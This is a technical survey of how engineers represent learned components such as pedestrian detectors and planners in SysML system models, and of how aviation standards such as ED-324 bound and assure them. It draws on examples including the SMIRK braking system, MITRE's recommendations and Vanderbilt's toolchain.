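# Representing machine-learning components in systems-engineering models of safety-critical vehicles, aircraft and weapons

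## What a system model says about a component, and what a learned component lacks

In model-based systems engineering (MBSE), the main record of a complex machine's design is a system model, which is a formal, machine-readable description of the machine's requirements, parts, interfaces, behaviour and checks. Engineers of aircraft, road vehicles and weapons use such models to track what each part must do, how the parts fit together and how to check whether they work. In the older approach, engineers spread the same information across requirement documents, drawings and test plans, and keep these consistent by hand.

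Many of these machines now contain learned components, parts whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from instructions that engineers wrote. The usual example is camera software that detects pedestrians. Engineers can easily show such a component's inputs, its outputs and the computer it runs on in a system model. It is harder for them to specify exactly what the component must do, which part of it does that, and what test would show whether it does.

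### What the model records

The usual language for a system model is SysML, the Systems Modeling Language. The Object Management Group (OMG), an industry consortium, maintains it. In the press release *Object Management Group Approves Final Adoption of the SysML V2 Specification* (2025), OMG's chairman described SysML as the most widely used systems engineering standard. OMG formally approved version 2 in June 2025. According to OMG's *SST AIAA Award* page, work on that version began in late 2017 and involved more than 200 people from over 80 organisations.

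SysML version 1 adapted UML, a notation for software diagrams. Version 2 is built on its own core language, KerML, as *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* (2026) explains. OMG defined KerML in first-order logic, so a statement in a model has a definite meaning that software can check. Engineers can now write a model as text, like program code, as well as draw it, and other tools can query and update the model through a standard programming interface. OMG's *SysML v2* page adds that the language is not a panacea and needs good tools, a working method and people who understand the domain.

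Suppose an uncrewed ground vehicle carries supplies along a track where people also walk. Its radar measures an object's distance and how fast the vehicle is closing on it. Its camera feeds a detector, a neural network trained on labelled images, which reports whether a person is in view. If a collision is near and the detector reports a person, the vehicle brakes. A system model of this vehicle would contain the kinds of elements below. The definitions, except that of behaviour, follow *A System Model Generation Benchmark from Natural Language Requirements* (2025), which draws on the official SysML training material.

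| Kind of element | What it records | In the ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Part | A piece of the system, which may contain further parts | Radar, camera, detector, brakes |
| Port | A point where a part exposes a service or a flow to others | The detector's image input and its "person" output |
| Attribute | A property with a value | Speed, time to collision |
| Behaviour | Actions and the order in which they happen | Measure, detect, decide, brake |
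| Constraint | An expression that is either true or false | Time to collision is under 4 seconds |
| Requirement | A capability or limit that the system must meet | Brake when a collision with a person is imminent |
| Verification | A test or analysis that shows whether a requirement holds | Drive at a dummy and record whether the vehicle stops |

A requirement in version 2 has more structure than a sentence of text. It is a specialised constraint that joins wording and logic, in the description given by *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* (2026). Damera, Matheu and Baras (2026), in *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering*, set out the form. A requirement names a subject, the thing it applies to, followed by two groups of constraints. The assumed constraints are the conditions that must hold around the subject, and the required constraints are what the subject must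 then deliver. Logically the whole is an if-then statement: if every assumed constraint is true, every required one must be true as well. In the textual notation, one requirement for the ground vehicle might look like this:

```
requirement def CollisionAlert {
    subject vehicle : GroundVehicle;
    assume constraint { vehicle.radarWorking }
    require constraint { vehicle.timeToCollision >= 4 [s] or vehicle.alert }
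}
```

If the radar works, the vehicle must raise an alert whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. If the radar fails, the vehicle meets this requirement whatever it does, so the engineers need another requirement for that case.

Links connect the requirement to the rest of the model. A derivation link connects it to the broader requirement it came from, and an allocation link assigns it to a part. A satisfy link records the claim that the design meets the requirement, and a verification link points to the evidence for that claim.

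### One braking requirement, from vehicle to test

Even ordinary brakes need many of these links. In *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (2018), written for the US road safety agency, Becker, Arthur and Brewer applied ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, to a system with antilock brakes and stability control. They derived eight safety goals for the vehicle, with test scenarios for each, and 198 functional safety requirements for components such as the control module, pedal assembly and wheel speed sensors. They also gave each hazard an assurance level, which sets how rigorous development must be. In the car industry, this level depends on how often the dangerous situation arises, how severe the harm would be and how well a driver could control it.

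A smaller system lets one requirement stay in view from top to bottom. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, built and documented SMIRK, an emergency braking system for a simulated car. It works much like the ground vehicle's: radar finds an object, and a trained detector decides from the camera image whether the object is a pedestrian. The top safety requirement is to brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. (The team rated a missed pedestrian as highly controllable, because the driver can still brake. An uncrewed vehicle would get no such credit.)

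Conventional software determines whether a collision is "imminent", which the engineers defined as a time to collision of under four seconds, assuming constant motion. They took the threshold from an earlier reference design and checked it against braking distances at different speeds. They then assigned the calculation to a component called Radar Logic. In the simplest case, its code divides a distance by a closing speed and compares the result with four. A tester can give it an object 36 metres ahead, closing at 10 metres per second, and expect an alert, since the time to collision is 3.6 seconds. At 44 metres there should be no alert. Anyone who reads the code can see that it makes a single comparison, so passing both tests is good evidence that it also handles untested distances correctly.

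Refining "imminent" into a number makes this possible. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains that high-level requirements are often too vague to connect to code, so engineers first turn them into low-level requirements that are concrete enough.

Some organisations make the whole chain compulsory. Under NASA's *SWE-052*, a software engineering rule, managers of Class A, B and C projects must trace higher-level requirements to software requirements, and those to design, code and verification, in both directions. Engineers can follow the links down to find requirements that nobody implemented, and up to find "orphans", such as code with no requirement behind it. The team then has to decide whether it needs each orphan. If the four seconds become five, the links also show which design, code and tests need rechecking.

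### Where the chain breaks

The same steps work at first for the other half of SMIRK's requirement, the word "pedestrian". Borg and colleagues refined it into a requirement that the detector identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios whenever the time to collision is under four seconds. Which scenarios are valid depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions for which engineers design a system or component (car and aviation documents apply the term at different levels). SMIRK's ODD is deliberately limited to a single-lane asphalt road through open fields, in clear daylight, at speeds up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and no more than one pedestrian.

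The low-level requirement should come next, and it should be precise enough to write code from. The constraint might be that if the image contains a person, the detector reports one. An engineer can enter that in a SysML model with an attribute called `containsPerson`, and the tool will accept it. But unlike the radar constraint, this one has no formula behind it. SMIRK's camera delivers 752 by 480 pixels, about 361,000 in all, and the vehicle needs a trained detector because nobody knows how to write down which combinations of them show a person.

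Ordinary language does not help much either. In the white paper *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, engineers from Airbus, Renault, Thales and others, use the example of a pedestrian. The dictionary definition, a person going on foot, leaves out people in wheelchairs. Replacing "pedestrian" with "person" leads to "human", and so on without end. They concede that any non-mathematical definition has this weakness. It is more serious in machine learning because the concept is so far from the data, which are only pixels. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes the same difficulty in specifying that an image contains a car.

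Developers of a learned component supply examples in place of a rule. The National Academies describe the component's specification as a set of training examples, and *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities* (2022) treats the data as its detailed requirements. Delseny and colleagues conclude that the dataset is part of the specification and has to be correct, complete and consistent like the rest of it. Borg and colleagues specified the data for a pedestrian detector thoroughly. They wrote requirements on the data (pedestrians at paces from standing still to running at 15 km/h, at distances from 10 to 100 metres) and a matrix linking these to the requirements on the detector, but two of the detector's requirements link to no data requirement. One of them limits how often the detector may miss a pedestrian within five consecutive frames,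 which arguably matters more for braking than its score on any single frame.

There is no usable link from the data to the implementation. SMIRK's detector is an off-the-shelf network design with about 7.5 million parameters. A training algorithm set their values, and none of them is there because of a particular requirement. As a result, according to *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022), a machine-learning model cannot achieve the traceability objectives of DO-178C, the standard for airborne software. The paper's workaround works for Level D software, a low assurance level at which the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply.

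*Grand Challenges of Traceability* (2017) had already raised the question of whether a link from "stop for crossing pedestrians" should lead to specific parts of the network or to the pictures of pedestrians used to train it. SMIRK's links lead to the pictures. With links like these, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), engineers can show that the component handles single examples of a requirement, but not that it handles every case. Seven of the 19 practitioners interviewed for *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) brought up traceability. They described how hard it is to find the source of a missed performance target in a mixture of learned models and ordinary code, and they wanted links to datasets and driving scenarios as well as to requirements.

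The test at the end of the chain remains, but it takes a different form. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020) point out in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* that boundary testing, which worked for the radar, does not carry over to learned components, because nobody can specify the boundary between images that show a person and images that don't. Testers instead compare the detector's output with labelled data. For each of SMIRK's test images, the simulator supplies a box around the pedestrian, and a detection counts as correct if the area shared by the detector's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover together. Borg and colleagues show one image where the figure was only 0.3 because the detector's box was too small, so the detection was counted as a false alarm. But the image did contain a pedestrian, and braking would have been right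 if that pedestrian had been on a collision course.

### Four separate problems

People often sum all this up by calling neural networks "black boxes". That runs together at least four things, which need different remedies.

**Incomplete specification** means that no explicit rule defines what the component should do for every input. Nobody can collect data for every possible input, so a specification made of data will always have gaps, as the National Academies acknowledge. Safety then depends on the assumption that the component behaves sensibly between its examples. Sometimes the component learns an unintended pattern that fits the examples just as well. The National Academies mention a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. Inspecting the network might well expose such a mistake, but it would not supply the missing definition of a bear.

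**Opacity** means that engineers cannot read the implementation. Morikawa and Matsubara write that this makes the root cause of a wrong output very hard to find and exhaustive review of the internals difficult. Opacity and incomplete specification can each occur without the other. Delseny and colleagues class linear models as easy to interpret, but a linear model trained on the same pictures would have the same gaps in its specification. A large neural network trained to reproduce the time-to-collision formula would be opaque, although its specification would be complete.

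**Statistical error** would remain even with good data and a readable model. Objects that are far away or in fog are ambiguous, and training tends to favour accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. In SMIRK's independent tests, the detector scored 96.1 per cent within 80 metres, against a target of 93, but its false alarms came to 0.21 per cent of images, twice the permitted rate. Adding an anomaly detector, which rejects images unlike the training data, cut false alarms to 0.015 per cent but raised the share of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 0.18 to 3.2 per cent, still inside the limit of 7. Error rates also varied within the image. Without the anomaly detector, the system missed about one in fifty pedestrians overall, but about one in six of those at the edge of the picture.

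This fits poorly with a satisfy link, which cannot express that a component usually meets its requirement. Damera and colleagues note that the claim that a component meets its requirement covers every run it could produce. A sample of runs can only bound the probability of a violation.

**Change after retraining** is a problem more for the test evidence than for the component itself. The National Academies expect vehicles in open surroundings to meet new kinds of object even within their stated operating conditions, so developers have to keep collecting data and retraining. When a programmer edits conventional code, engineers can use trace links to find which tests to repeat. They have no such links for retraining, which can change millions of parameters at once. Morikawa and Matsubara conclude that engineers must revalidate the whole system after any retraining. This would apply even to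 a detector that had never made a mistake, because its tests were run with the old weights.

### Six answers

No single technique deals with all four problems. Engineers and regulators have come up with six partial answers:

- Mark the component in the system model as learned, and record its data and training there.
- Bound its operating conditions, so that it has to work only where its data apply.
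- Describe it by its error rates, and design the rest of the system to tolerate them.
- Surround it with conventional safeguards that catch its mistakes.
- Argue its safety in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers call it a safety case.
- Judge it by the mission, meaning by whether the whole system does its job with the component in it.

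They are usually combined. SMIRK uses four: a narrow ODD, numerical error targets, a "safety cage" that includes hand-written sanity checks (such as a rule that pedestrians cannot be in the air), and a safety case that draws on 34 artefacts. These support a single detector on an empty road in a simulator, and Borg and colleagues still warn against ever using it in a real vehicle.

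## Marking learned components in SysML

The least disruptive way to represent a learned component is to label it in the existing modelling language. Engineers can still model a detector or a planner as a part with inputs and outputs, and attach SysML's requirements, constraints and behaviour diagrams to it. Standard SysML has no place to record that a part is learned, what type of model it contains or which data its developers trained it on, but engineers can add one.

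In SysML version 1, engineers add a new kind of element, with its own properties, by defining a label called a stereotype. They collect related stereotypes in a profile. *Integrating AI Planning Semantics into SysML System Models* (2025) explains that a profile extends the language without altering its core specification. In version 2, metadata and library definitions serve the same purpose.

### MITRE's recommendations for a ground vehicle

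Pomales, Morris-King and colleagues (2024) worked out this approach for the people who test US military systems in *Enhancing Evaluation and Testing of AI-Enabled Systems in the DoD*. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. The Pentagon office that oversees testing during development sponsored the work, which is part of a broader MITRE test framework. The team took a SysML model of an autonomous ground vehicle from the Army Research Laboratory and added an "online planner", an AI component that plans while the vehicle operates. They then recommended a use for each SysML diagram type.

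The marking starts with block diagrams, which show a system's parts and the connections between them. The learned planner gets its own block, coloured pink in the example, with its inputs and outputs drawn as connections to the conventional parts. Testers can use the diagram to see which data to vary, even if they know nothing about how the planner reaches a decision. For instance, if the planner receives positions from GPS and obstacles from a laser scanner, a tester can feed it a position that contradicts the scan.

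Engineers then use constraints to state the range of outputs that the system may produce, and an automated test can compare each output with these limits. Pomales and colleagues also suggest limits on the component's accuracy, its confidence in its decisions and the computing power it uses.

Output limits suit some learned components much better than others. *AI-Enhanced Autonomous Formation Flying* (Luc and Dion, 2024) gives an example where they fit well. Luc and Dion, who work for the engineering software vendor Ansys, used a SysML version 2 method to design a learned component that steers one F-16 behind another. The aircraft must stay between 250 and 500 feet apart, which anyone with position data can check. A planner's speed or route can be checked similarly. But a person detector outputs only yes or no, and both are always within range, so a limit cannot distinguish a missed person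 from a correct report of an empty track.

Activity diagrams show the steps of a process, divided into lanes by who or what performs them. MITRE's team would put the AI component in one lane and people in others, so testers can see which human decisions come before and after the component's work. This matters for accountability because, if an operator approves each route, testing the planner alone leaves out the step where a person might catch a bad one. The team also drew the retraining process as an activity diagram and recommends marking the points where the vehicle automatically records test data.

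A sequence diagram shows the messages that parts exchange, in time order. Pomales and colleagues advise marking which participants are AI components, so that testers can find everything upstream and downstream of them. This is meant to help with updates. Retesting the whole system after every change to a learned model may cost too much, so testers need to know which dependencies to cover with automated tests. This advice is hard to reconcile with Morikawa and Matsubara's conclusion that any retraining calls for revalidating the whole system. The diagram shows which parts receive the planner's messages, but not which of the planner's decisions changed in the update.

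Parametric diagrams relate quantities through constraints. The team would use them to record the range of conditions in which the vehicle has to work, which testers can then compare with the training data. If the model includes steep slopes and the developers collected data only on flat ground, testers can easily see the gap. This comparison requires a recorded slope for each piece of data, so the team limits the recommendation to cases where proper metadata exist.

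A stereotype can mark requirements that concern AI and give them extra properties. It can also mark the learned component itself and record the type of model (such as a language model or computer vision), the product or library it came from, its training dataset and any data it has taken in since deployment.

The team's recommendations help a tester decide where to look. In their presentation, they note that modelling an AI system that lacks common sense will not fix that problem, and that testers still need rigorous behavioural tests.

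### Generating the training code

*Model-Driven Engineering Method to Support the Formalization of Machine Learning using SysML* (Raedler, Mangler and Rinderle-Ma, 2023) uses labels to describe how engineers make a learned component, whereas MITRE's labels describe the component from the outside. Each step of the work, such as loading a file, converting dates or training an algorithm, becomes a block in a SysML version 1 model. The block's label, a SysML stereotype, specifies the kind of step and its required settings. A block for a data file, for example, needs the file's path and text encoding. When one block is part of another, it serves as that block's input. A state diagram gives the order in which the steps run.

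All these stereotypes descend from a single one called `ML`, so software can recognise every machine-learning step in the model. Some are deliberately unfinished so that an engineer can enter a "data transformation" early in a project and decide later which one to use. The method groups the blocks into packages that follow CRISP-DM, a standard process for data-mining projects that runs from understanding the business problem to deployment, but it leaves out the deployment phase.

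The team tried the method on a weather station, which forecasts from its sensor data, and a 3D printer. The printer's camera photographs each layer, a pretrained network compares the photograph with the intended shape, and the printer stops if the two differ too much. Neither case is safety-critical, and a printer failure would at worst waste some filament.

The companion paper *Code Generation for Machine Learning using Model-Driven Engineering and SysML* (Raedler, Rupp and colleagues, 2023) describes a generator that turns such models into working programs. The generator follows the state diagram from block to block, uses each block's stereotype name to find a matching code template, and fills in the template with the block's settings. In the weather example, one block lists the inputs (rain, wind, and highest and lowest temperature), the quantity to predict and the number 0.7. From this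 the generator produces a few lines of Python that set aside 70 per cent of the records for training. A separate file links stereotypes to templates, so engineers can add new functions or switch to another programming language without rewriting the generator.

The entries in the model therefore affect how the component is trained. If an engineer changes 0.7 to 0.8 and runs the generator again, the program trains on different data. Under MITRE's scheme, changing the name of the training dataset in the model would not affect the component.

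The code is generated from the model, but neither programmers' edits to that code nor the results of training flow back into the model. The generator checks that the code is valid Python but not that the steps make sense. A block's output depends on the code behind its stereotype and does not appear in the model, so two programmers could implement the same model differently. Engineers can also draw connections that nobody could implement. If the stereotypes are too much trouble, they can paste code into a `CustomCode` block, which the method's inventors regard as misuse.

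Rädler's doctoral thesis, *Model-Driven Techniques for Integrating Data Engineering into Systems Engineering* (2024), later made modelling and code generation the last two steps of a four-step method. The first two steps are holding workshops to find out where a company could use its data, and fitting the new application into existing processes. The thesis is about helping engineers analyse data while they develop products, and it contains little about the hazards of putting a learned component into a vehicle.

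### Rewards as part of the model

Developers often have no labelled examples for training a planner, so they may use reinforcement learning, in which the planner tries actions in a simulation and receives numerical rewards or penalties. The reward rule then largely determines what the planner learns, as labelled data do for a detector.

*Towards a deep reinforcement learning integration into model-based systems engineering* (Trentsios, Wolf and Gerhard, 2023) presents a way to put that rule into SysML using a "reward machine", a state machine that attaches rewards to states. In its example, a warehouse robot has to deliver a package. The robot receives small penalties until the package is in the delivery zone, when it receives a large reward and the training episode ends. A second reward machine covers obstacles. Hitting a crate brings a large penalty and ends the episode, whereas hitting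 a wall brings a smaller penalty and the episode continues. These outcomes differ because, under the requirements, the robot *must* avoid crates and *should* avoid walls.

This lets engineers trace the requirement about crates to the constraint that defines a collision, and then to a penalty that the training algorithm uses directly. The pedestrian detector in the previous section had no such link. The link does not guarantee that the robot meets the requirement, because training maximises total reward, and a robot that scrapes a wall and delivers sooner might receive more reward than one that drives carefully. But a reviewer who sees the penalties beside the requirements can at least ask whether the penalties are large enough.

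An activity diagram represents the training as three lessons. The first has no obstacles, and the package is close to its destination. The later lessons add obstacles and more varied starting positions. The robot moves to the next lesson when its reward reaches a threshold, and training counts as failed if this takes too many episodes. A final run checks the result with learning switched off.

The model also helps when the design changes. Trentsios and colleagues replace the robot's forklift with a gripper and change its drive type. The task and the reward machines stay the same, but the developers have to change the network's output layer and retrain the network.

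They kept the example simple on purpose and give no figures for how well a trained robot performs. They also concede that unless somebody connects the SysML model to the simulator, engineers have to rebuild the rewards and training steps there, and the two versions can become inconsistent. The method used SysML 1.6, but they expected version 2 to handle design variants better.

### Linking the model to data and evidence

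*Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2019) describes the oldest of these designs, which went furthest in connecting a learned component to its data. The design is a toolchain built at Vanderbilt University with funding from the US Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It borrows its block diagrams from SysML and adds separate modelling languages for experiments, training and safety cases.

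A component in this toolchain can have several implementations, some conventional and some learned. The main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline along the seabed. Its conventional path planner received the pipe's true position from the simulator. The team ran this planner on many pipe layouts, with and without random disturbances, and used the recordings to train a neural network planner that uses camera images instead. They then switched the same system model to the learned planner and measured how well the vehicle maintained its distance from the pipe.

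The toolchain stores each dataset on a server along with the configuration that produced it, and keeps a record in the model that engineers can use to retrieve the dataset. It also keeps every earlier version of the model. The safety case, which has about 100 blocks, is in the same environment. One of its claims is that the learned planner outputs a safe heading. A reviewer can go directly from the evidence for this claim to the planner's block in the system model and to the test data.

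In this toolchain the name of the training data links to the data itself, whereas in MITRE's scheme it is only text. The linked data are narrow, though. In the training runs the seabed was flat, the water was clear, and the pipe never changed size or colour. The toolchain makes these limits easy to find, but someone still has to decide whether the data are good enough.

Later work has automated more of the exchange between model and tests. Sprockhoff, Lukic and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Systems Engineering for AI-Based Systems*, generated runnable test scenarios from a model of the conditions in which an AI system for locating threats would operate. Baras, Damera and colleagues (2026), in *IDDMBSE*, connected a SysML model of a ground robot to its software and to a simulator, and sent the results back into the model. In one test, three robots each had a mission written as a logical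 formula. The tool scored each completed route and entered the score in the robot's block, where a positive score meant success. Two robots passed, with scores of 0.199 and 0.999. The third scored −0.04, a slight violation, which an engineer could see in the same model as the requirement.

Baras and colleagues name SysML version 1 as their main limitation. Their link to the running software depended on one vendor's tools and on fragile connections through the graphical interface. They are rebuilding the system in version 2 to remove both dependencies. *A SysML v2 Domain Library for ROS 2 Robot Architectures* (Damera and Baras, 2026), part of the same shift, provides ready-made definitions for ROS 2, a common software framework for robots that each project previously had to model for itself. A library of definitions for learned components could spread in the same way. Baras and colleagues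 write that industry still treats learned components as black boxes, plugging them into a conventional model and working out the safety argument afterwards.

### Modelling the engineers' work

The French research programme Confiance.ai modelled the work that engineers do on a learned component, and the software tools they need for it, rather than the component itself. *MBSE to Support Engineering of Trustworthy AI-Based Critical Systems* (Awadid, Robert and Langlois, 2024) describes the model. The model uses the Arcadia modelling method and its tool, Capella, instead of SysML.

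Their diagrams are nested, so an engineer can open the step "evaluate the trained model", find "evaluate robustness" inside it, and open that to reach individual tests. At this level, the model includes specific advice that engineers should first disturb the input data and measure how far the component departs from its normal behaviour. They should attempt a mathematical proof of robustness only if the results are satisfactory, because proofs require substantial resources.

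The other designs label a detector as needing special treatment, but they don't set out the treatment, as a process model does. The project also bears on whether existing modelling languages suffice, because Capella's built-in concepts did not fit and the programme had a plug-in made for it. In 2024 the model did not yet cover every engineering step. The researchers had tried the individual methods on use cases but had not yet tested whether they worked in sequence.

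### The detector in SysML version 2

The fragment below shows how much such labels achieve. It describes, in SysML version 2, the person detector of the uncrewed ground vehicle from the previous section. The names and values are invented, the line numbers are not part of the language, and the definitions of the two port types are left out. *Uncertainty Modeling for SysML v2* explains that version 2 separates definitions from usages. `part def` therefore describes a kind of part, and `part` places one in a design.

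```
 1  metadata def LearnedComponent {
 2      attribute modelType : String;
 3      attribute trainingData : String;
 4      attribute weights : String;
 5  }
 6  part def PersonDetector {
 7      @LearnedComponent {
 8          modelType = "image detection network";
 9          trainingData = "track-images-4";
10          weights = "detector-4.2";
11      }
12      port image : ImagePort;
13      port result : DetectionPort;
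14  }
15  requirement def ReportPerson {
16      subject detector : PersonDetector;
17      assume constraint { detector.image.illuminance >= 1000 [lx] }
18      require constraint {
19          detector.image.containsPerson implies detector.result.person }
20  }
21  part detector : PersonDetector;
22  satisfy requirement reportPerson : ReportPerson by detector;
```

| Lines | What the engineer commits to | What remains unsaid |
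|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | The label has places for three facts about a learned part | Which parts must carry the label |
| 6, 14 | The detector is a distinct kind of part | How it works inside |
| 7, 11 | This kind of part is learned | What engineers must do differently as a result |
| 8 | It is an image detection network | Its design and size |
| 9 | Its developers trained it on a named dataset | What the images show, and who labelled them |
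| 10 | It runs one particular set of trained values | Whether those values really came from that dataset |
| 12–13 | Images come in at one port and results leave at another | How an image leads to a result |
| 15–16, 20 | The requirement applies to the detector alone | Whether the vehicle brakes in time |
| 17 | The requirement applies only in good light (at least 1,000 lux) | Fog, glare, a dirty lens, and what should happen in the dark |
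| 18–19 | If the image contains a person, the detector reports one | What counts as a person, at what distance, and how many false alarms are acceptable |
| 21 | The design contains one such detector | Whether another part checks its results |
| 22 | The detector meets the requirement | The evidence, and how often the detector fails |

Line 19 is flawed because a detector that reports a person in every image satisfies it, and the vehicle would never move. The engineer could replace `implies` with `==`, so that the detector must report a person if and only if there is one. But then no real detector would comply, because a single mistake in good light makes line 22 false. Researchers have proposed uncertainty extensions to SysML to deal with this.

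Lines 7 to 11 are useful for finding learned components in a large model. *Towards Formalising Stakeholder Context using SysML v2* describes how engineers can define a view that filters a model's contents. A tester could use such a view to list every part with the `LearnedComponent` label, even in a model with thousands of parts from dozens of suppliers.

### The objection that a label is not a specification

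None of this specifies what the detector must do. If an engineer deletes lines 7 to 11, every requirement in the fragment keeps the same meaning. If the developers retrain the detector, the engineer can change "detector-4.2" to "detector-4.3" on line 10, and line 22 still records that the requirement is met, although the tests used the old version.

A model can have all its parts in place and still be incomplete. *Models as Governed Interfaces for AI-Native MBSE* (Gower, 2026) examines a public SysML version 2 reconstruction of Apollo 11 that Gower considers exemplary by current standards. The model often omits the reason for a value, its source, the evidence for it and how certain it is. Gower worries that AI software reading the model will fill these gaps with guesses, but a human reader would find the same gaps. If engineers label a learned component in such a model, the label is one more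 statement without recorded support.

The objection is valid but limited, because it disputes a claim that the main proponents do not make. Pomales and colleagues offer their labels as an aid to testers and insist on behavioural tests as well. Since nobody would copy the training data into SysML, a system model can at most direct engineers to the right data and test results. The quality of that link therefore matters more than the label. Vanderbilt's toolchain answers much of the objection by letting a reviewer open the actual dataset, while a text field filled in two years ago answers very little of it.

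Of the four problems that make learned components hard to model, labels therefore help most with change after retraining, because they can record which data and which version an engineer tested. They don't make the component less opaque, complete its specification or reduce its statistical error, though they may show testers where to expect the last two problems.

### Evidence of benefit

Pomales and colleagues left measuring the usefulness of each recommendation to future work. No results appear to be public as of December 2026, so the case for MITRE's scheme rests on its logic and one worked example.

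The closest thing to a measurement is a user study by Raedler and colleagues. They gave six computer scientists and six mechanical engineers about ten minutes of introduction and then three tasks: explaining a model, changing the type of an input file and adding a step that rescales data. Most of the tasks went well, even though several of the engineers rated their own knowledge of data science near the bottom of the scale. Average scores on a standard usability questionnaire were between 71 and 77 out of 100, somewhat higher than the scores of most products that researchers have rated with it. Participants described the workload as moderate.

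These results show that mechanical engineers can read and edit such a model. They don't show that the model improves anything, since no group did the same tasks with ordinary code or documents, and nobody counted faults found or hours saved on a real project. The researchers suspect that participants were partly rating the modelling software, and they doubt that the engineers could have modelled an application of their own.

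Baras and colleagues started with 8,192 possible combinations of sensors for a ground robot, and their method cut these to 92 by calculation and then to seven that needed simulation. The reduction comes from the optimisation, which would work equally well on a list of sensors in a spreadsheet. The result supports analysing a design before simulating it, but it is only weak evidence for putting learned components into SysML.

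The evidence for model-based engineering in general is not much better. A literature review, *Value and benefits of model-based systems engineering (MBSE)* (2021), found that two thirds of the claimed benefits were supported only by the perception of the people claiming them. Only two papers reported measured evidence. Military testers, MITRE's intended audience, have had little chance to add to this evidence. Jacques and Stern (2025), of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, write that defence testing still relies largely on documents.

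In a simple experiment, researchers could give two teams of testers the same vehicle, with the same faults planted in its learned planner, and count how many each team finds. One team would use a labelled system model and the other would use conventional documents.

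## The avionics approach of bounding a component by its operating conditions

Labels in a system model let a tester find an aircraft's learned components and see the data behind them, but a regulator has to decide whether the aircraft may fly. Aviation regulators and standards bodies are converging on the view that they can approve a learned component without anyone tracing each of its weights to a requirement, provided its developers draw a clear boundary around it, state the conditions in which it has to work, and control the data and training that produce it.

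Existing aviation rules assume that engineers work from requirements and models, that people can read and audit the design, and that the source code traces back to what the aircraft needs to do. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, lists these assumptions in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), slides for a meeting at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Learned components break all three. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) similarly writes that it may be difficult to describe the behaviour of learned components fully by passing requirements down from system to part.

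### The ML constituent

The committee's draft standard is numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. Its central term is the ML constituent, a bounded set of one or more learned models together with the data processing they need to run. Engineers assure the models and the processing as one entity. For a camera that detects other aircraft, the constituent would include the code that crops and rescales each image, because changing the rescaling changes the network's input. It would not include the cockpit display.

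Aviation standards divide equipment into items, which are pieces of software or hardware that engineers develop and check separately. A constituent can contain several items, such as a conventional program that prepares the images, the processor, and the software that holds the network. It can also be part of a single item, such as a small network inside a large, otherwise conventional program. The committee wanted both forms so that engineers could isolate the new technology wherever it occurs without changing the standards that cover the rest of the equipment.

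| Level | Standard | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft and its systems | ARP4754 / ED-79 | Developing a system from its requirements |
| Aircraft and its systems | ARP4761 / ED-135 | Assessing how bad each failure would be |
| ML constituent | ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Data, training and checks on the learned model |
| Software items | DO-178 / ED-12 | Developing and verifying software |
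| Hardware items | DO-254 / ED-80 | Developing and verifying electronic hardware |

Engineers first decide what the system must do, assess its failures and give each part an assurance level. At the boundary of the machine-learning constituent they switch to the new standard, which covers the work from data to trained model. Once the model is ready to install, the committee treats it as software, which is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This rule is hard to apply to a component that is sometimes wrong, so the committee treats safety in machine learning as performance at set thresholds with an accepted amount of error. A "correct" model is then one that stays within its error limits.

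*Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) explains that EASA wants applicants to label every component and function in the system's architecture as based on machine learning or not. This gives the labels from the previous section an official use, determining which parts must go through the new process.

The committee's August 2025 draft of Issue 1 covers only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples, and only models that stop learning before they enter service. It would exclude the planners in the previous section that learned from rewards. It also leaves out information security and human factors, which the committee is covering in separate reports.

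The other limit is on assurance levels, which in aviation run from A, for functions whose failure could cause a catastrophe, to E, for functions with no effect on safety. Level C is for "major" failures, such as those that significantly reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. Developers cannot use the standard for a function that the hazard assessment puts above level C, or above the equivalent grades for air traffic control equipment. Level C would still be an advance. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, the 2022 paper, found a route through the existing software standard only for level D.

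All of this could change, because EUROCAE's *WG-114* committee page still listed ED-324 as a draft in late October 2026, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The committee had earlier aimed to publish in June 2026, after a first SAE ballot that closed in April 2025 drew about 1,800 comments. Worked use cases and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027.

### The W-shaped process

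EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for its method of developing a constituent. Werner and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) summarise the definition as all the actions needed to ensure, with enough confidence, that developers find and correct errors in the learning process, so that the constituent performs as required. Learning assurance therefore examines the learning process as much as the finished network.

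Aerospace engineers usually draw development as a V. On the way down they split requirements into smaller ones until somebody can build each part, and on the way up they test the parts, the systems and finally the aircraft against the requirements at each height. A learned component gets two Vs side by side, which together look like a W. As *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the draft standard, one V covers design and validation, and the other covers implementation and verification on the hardware that will fly. In outline, the work goes as follows:

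1. Engineers pass requirements from the system to the constituent and state the conditions in which it has to work.
2. They collect data, label them and check that they cover those conditions.
3. They choose a type of model, train it and test it on data that it has not seen. If it falls short, they go back to the data or the training settings.
4. They convert the trained model into a program for the aircraft's own computer.
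5. They test that program on that computer, and then test the constituent in the system against the requirements from step 1.

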